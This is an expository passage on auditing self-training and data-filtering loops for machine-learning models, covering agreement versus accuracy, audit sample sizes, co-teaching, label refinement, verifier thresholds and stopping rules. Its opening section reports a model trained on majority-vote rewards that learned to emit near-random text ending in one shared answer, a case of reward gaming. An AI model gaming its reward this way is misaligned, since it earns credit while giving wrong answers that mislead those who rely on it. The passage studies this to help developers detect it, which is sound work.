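A filtering loop automatically produces statistics such as the model's confidence, how often its answers agree, and how many items the filter accepts. None of these is calculated using the correct answers, so they can all improve while the error rate rises. To measure the error rate, developers have to check a sample of items using information from outside the loop.

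### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and rewarded every answer that matched the majority. When the model trained on about 17,400 hard problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as when it was rewarded for matching the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the model's attempts jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

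*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from another model trained this way, one on a question about a sugar solution and one on a question about a spinning wheel. Both times, the model's working contained the right answer, but its final answer was 0. It earned the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

Near-total agreement doesn't prove that a model has collapsed, either. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems from one mathematics contest, it settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy on them stayed high. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on majority answers with training on true answers for the same contest. Agreement rose much faster with majority answers, but accuracy didn't rise with it.

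Under some conditions, agreement shows that an answer is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked three models the same question about each version. If a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over L alternatives, no wrong answer can get more than 1/L of the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. With three equally common wrong answers, the limit is one third. If the wrong answers are all the same, L is 1, and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

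On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. An answer would typically need more than 67% to 75% of the votes to be safe, and on about half of these charts it would need even more. Estimating L also requires an answer key. Training on agreement makes the problem worse because it concentrates the model's errors on fewer answers. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own most common answers, accuracy fell in all five runs.

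Agreement also looks higher than it is when there are few attempts. Over eight attempts, a model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the more common one 64% of the time on average, because the attempts usually split unevenly.

### What should an audit include?

Developers need a fixed test set to see whether the filter has improved. People or programs label the test items without seeing the filter's outputs, and the items never enter the training pool. Developers then run each round's filter on the whole set and count false accepts and false rejects separately.

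Testing every filter on the same items makes small changes in the error rate much easier to detect. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 4%. If developers test each filter on a new random sample, they need about 3,400 items per sample for the drop to be twice its standard error. If they test both filters on the same items, and the new filter fixes the old one's errors on 1.5% of items and makes new errors on 0.5%, they need only about 800.

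However, a fixed test set gradually stops resembling the data in the loop, especially if the model writes harder items each round. Developers who keep choosing the filter version with the best score will also fit the filter to that set. So they need fresh random samples of both kept and rejected items from each round as well.

Suppose a filter keeps 80% of a pool. Auditors find 12 bad items among 400 kept ones (3%) and 100 good items among 400 rejected ones (25%). The filter error rate is then

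0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.4%

About two thirds of these errors are false rejects, which developers would miss if they sampled only kept items. By the same counts, the filter keeps 94% of the good items and 14% of the bad ones, so b/a is about 6.8. A fall in this ratio from round to round is an early sign of trouble, even if the kept data are still getting cleaner.

Developers should also report error rates by difficulty and type. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. An overall error rate can therefore hide a category in which most labels are wrong.

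### How much can a clean sample rule out?

Suppose auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen documents from the kept set and find nothing bad. If a share p of the kept documents were bad, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper limit on contamination is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of documents read. If the kept set contains a billion documents, this limit allows up to about a million bad ones. To lower the limit to 1,000 bad documents, auditors would have to read three million without finding a bad one.

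The limit is weaker for each individual category. If the 3,000 documents are spread evenly over ten categories, auditors have read only 300 from each, and up to 1% of a category could still be bad.

Auditors can find more errors by reading extra documents that scored close to the filter's threshold, but they then need to correct the overall error estimate for this oversampling. They also need to check documents that the filter accepted with high confidence, because systematic errors often get confident scores.

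All of these limits assume that auditors recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, a sample of 3,000 in which they find no errors gives a limit of 0.2%. If they never recognise a certain kind of error, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Developers can estimate how much auditors miss by secretly adding documents with known errors, but this only works for kinds of error the developers know about. An audit is also less useful if the auditors make the same mistakes as the filter, such as calling huskies wolves.

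### Which safeguard works against which error?

Rescoring the whole pool each round keeps random false rejects from accumulating. In the corpus example, where each round wrongly rejected 5% of the good documents, rescoring would leave 95% of them after five rounds instead of 77%. It doesn't recover good items that every version of the filter rejects, and it gives bad items another chance to get in.

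Keeping some unfiltered data limits how far a systematic error can spread. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) cites theoretical work on two ways to do this, either keeping the real data from earlier rounds or mixing in fresh real data at the best possible weight.

In the earlier example, the model's answers started out 60% correct. Without a safeguard, the share of correct answers peaked at 80.5%, and the systematic error eventually dominated. If a fifth of every training set comes from an unfiltered copy of the original answers, the share of correct answers peaks at only 76%, because the copy brings back random errors. But the systematic error levels off at 26%, and 67% of the answers stay correct however long the loop runs.

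Cross-checking two models helps with errors they don't share. In *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), two networks with the same design start from different random weights. For each small batch of images, each network computes its loss on the given labels, which is low when the network gives the label a high probability. Each network then picks the images with the lowest loss for the other to train on. With 45% of the labels wrong, the share picked falls from 100% to 55% over the first ten passes through the data, before the networks start to memorise wrong labels.

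Examples that the first network wrongly accepts would only make it more certain of its mistakes, but the second network may be less influenced by them. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network picks its own data | Two networks pick for each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, always the next class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

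The second network helped most when all the wrong labels in a class were the same. But correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones in every class, so the networks could learn the right pattern first. With the same kind of noise on CIFAR-100, the second network added only about 3 points.

Han and colleagues created the wrong labels themselves, so they could count how many of the picked labels were correct. On MNIST with random errors, both methods picked equally clean data, but the pair of networks was still slightly more accurate. This is another reason to count a filter's errors directly instead of inferring them from the trained model's accuracy.

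The two networks become less independent as they train. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the difference between the networks' predictions on MNIST and found that it shrank steadily. By the end, the pair worked much like a single network that picks its own data. Their remedy, Co-teaching+, uses only images on which the two networks disagree. From these, each network picks low-loss images for the other to train on.

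Co-teaching+ keeps its networks different by skipping every image on which they agree. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2% with 50% random label errors, but lowered it from 27.4% to 26.5% when 45% of the labels were moved to the next class. It also doesn't correct mistakes the networks already share, because it skips those images.

When one model supplies all the labels, developers can at least keep the labels fixed as the model trains. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model label every problem once, by majority vote, and trained on those labels throughout. This made training much more stable and worked about as well as updating the labels continually. They also tried training only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities, which prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Both methods leave the original model's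 systematic errors in the labels.

According to Yang and colleagues, one newer safeguard detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. They point out that such safeguards still depend on the model's own answers. Correcting a mistake that appears in all of those answers requires outside information, such as the result of running a program.

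### Can unreliable comparisons improve the labels?

Outside information can help even if it is often wrong. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, begin with questions and unreliable example answers. They then repeat four steps:

1. Split the questions into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
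2. Have each model answer the questions in the other half, so that it can't simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask a supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one. At most 15% of the answers change per round, starting with those where the supervisor is most confident.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the whole updated set.

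In one experiment, the small model Gemma 2B generated the example answers, and a second version of it served as the supervisor. Both had been trained on correct answers to other questions. The table shows the accuracy of a larger model, Mistral 7B, on school mathematics problems. The comparison method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on the supervisor's preferences without changing the example answers.

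| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing labels | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

The example answers also became more accurate over the rounds. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without using the supervisor, the trained models got worse on every task tested. The supervisor's comparisons were therefore needed, even though they came from a version of the same small model that had written the faulty answers.

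Ye and colleagues write that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half of the time, but this is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Suppose that, among pairs with exactly one right answer, the old answer is right three quarters of the time. A supervisor with 60% accuracy would then correct 15% of these pairs and spoil 30%, and would need more than 75% accuracy to improve the data. This could become a problem in later rounds, when most of the remaining answers are already good.

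In one test, workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, and other workers had up to a minute to compare two answers. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another chose the model's correct explanation instead. Over two rounds, replacing labels improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO did.

Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the new answers may no longer have been clearly better, or that they had become too complex to judge in the time allowed. Developers can't tell from the acceptance rate alone which explanation is right, but experts with more time could check a sample of the answers.

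### How strict should the filter be?

A stricter filter usually keeps cleaner data but less of it. In Han and colleagues' experiment on MNIST with 45% of the labels moved to the next class, keeping 55% of the images gave a test accuracy of 87.6%. Keeping 44% gave 97.9%, but keeping about a third gave only 69.5%.

Sheen and Zhou analyse this trade-off in linear regression. A first model with d coefficients learns from n real examples, so its typical prediction error is about √(d/n) when the noise in the real labels has a standard deviation of 1. It then labels m new inputs and adds random noise of size σ to each label. A verifier accepts labels within δ of the true value, and the next model trains on those. Because the verifier uses the true values, this theory applies to filters that have the correct answers and doesn't cover models that judge themselves.

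Adding noise to the labels can make the next model better. Suppose the first model predicts 5 where the true value is 3, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.5. Without noise, the verifier rejects this label and accepts only those the model already gets nearly right, so training on them reproduces the first model. If noise between −2.5 and −1.5 is added, the label passes, and training on it corrects the model. Too much noise leaves very few acceptable labels, so an intermediate amount works best. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to sampling temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary.

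If the noise is at least as large as the first model's typical error, δ is below σ and enough labels pass, the next model's error is roughly

(d/n) · (δ/σ)⁴ + dδσ/m

The first term is the error inherited from the first model, and halving δ divides it by 16. The second is random error from training on a limited number of labels. It also shrinks as δ falls, because the accepted labels' greater accuracy more than makes up for their smaller number.

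With too little noise, a strict verifier mostly accepts inputs on which the first model was already accurate. These inputs contain little evidence about where the model goes wrong, so the inherited error hardly shrinks. Similarly, if a language model gave the same answer every time it was asked a given question, a correctness check would mostly select questions the model can already solve.

A stricter filter can also do harm if training updates only s of the d coefficients and freezes the rest, as methods that fine-tune a small part of a model do. The frozen coefficients still contain their old errors. To fit the others, the procedure subtracts the frozen part of the prediction from each accepted label, and what remains contains the frozen part's error even if the label is perfect. This error varies from input to input and acts like noise that no filter can remove. When the added noise is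 large, the random error becomes approximately

sδσ/m + sσ(d − s)/(mnδ)

The second term grows as δ shrinks, because fewer accepted labels average out the frozen part's error. The two terms are equal when δ is √((d − s)/n), and the random error rises again below that point. In one of Sheen and Zhou's simulations, 10 of 20 coefficients were frozen and n was 2,000, so the two terms are equal at a δ of about 0.07. The first model's typical error was 0.1.

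They also tested this on real data by predicting how similar people find two sentences, on a scale from 0 to 5. A linear model with 762 coefficients made the predictions, and the filter accepted generated scores that were close to the human ones. An intermediate threshold worked best whether they updated all the coefficients or only half. When they kept the number of accepted items constant, a strict threshold worked best, so strict filters probably did harm mainly by leaving too little data. The human scores are noisy too, so the filter wasn't checking against the exact truth.

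Sheen and Zhou also prove that repeated rounds can shrink the initial error geometrically when training updates all the coefficients. If δ/σ is small enough, each batch is large enough and the squared initial error is at most σ², the bound on the initial error's contribution is multiplied in each round by

(2/9) · (δ/σ)⁴

At δ/σ = 0.3, this factor is about 0.0018, assuming 0.3 is small enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't give the exact limit. The total error doesn't fall to zero because each batch adds sampling error of order dδσ/m, but this sampling error doesn't build up over the rounds, and larger batches reduce it. Progress is slow if the threshold is loose compared with the noise. The number of rounds needed to remove a fixed share of the initial error grows at least in proportion to (δ/σ)², so at δ = 10σ it would take on the order of 100 rounds.

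These guarantees depend on the verifier being centred on the truth. When the verifier was biased, Yi and colleagues' loop converged to the verifier's centre instead.

### When should the loop stop?

In each round, developers should record the filter's errors on the fixed test set, the results of the fresh audit and the model's accuracy on separate labelled problems. The acceptance rate and agreement are useful only alongside these measurements. If acceptance and agreement keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model and the filter are probably converging on the same mistakes.

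Auditors can detect this earlier by grouping errors by kind, which requires recording what was wrong with each answer, such as a particular false assumption or missing step, and not just whether it was wrong. In the example with 60% correct answers and no unfiltered data mixed in, the total error rate starts to rise only in round 3, and by too little for an audit of 1,000 answers to detect. But an audit of that size, done before filtering, would on average find the systematic error 100 times at the start and 143 times after round 1. That increase is almost three times the standard error of the difference. Developers could then collect outside labels for that kind of item before the mistake spreads further.

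A sudden collapse is much easier to detect. Shafayat and colleagues found that labelling 1% of their problems, about 170, was enough to choose a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests. But with one answer per problem, a set of this size has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so it can't reliably distinguish two rounds with similar accuracy.

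They also found that the model's output probabilities suddenly moved far from those of the original model when accuracy began to fall. Developers can measure this shift without labels, but a large shift isn't always bad. Ye and colleagues' label replacement changed the model more than DPO did and gave better results.

If accuracy no longer improves by more than its measurement error, another round is hard to justify. Developers should save the model and the selected data from every round so that they can return to the best one. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so developers need to measure the final model on a second labelled set that they haven't used for any earlier choice. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule works without clean labels only if the errors in the original labels average out to zero.
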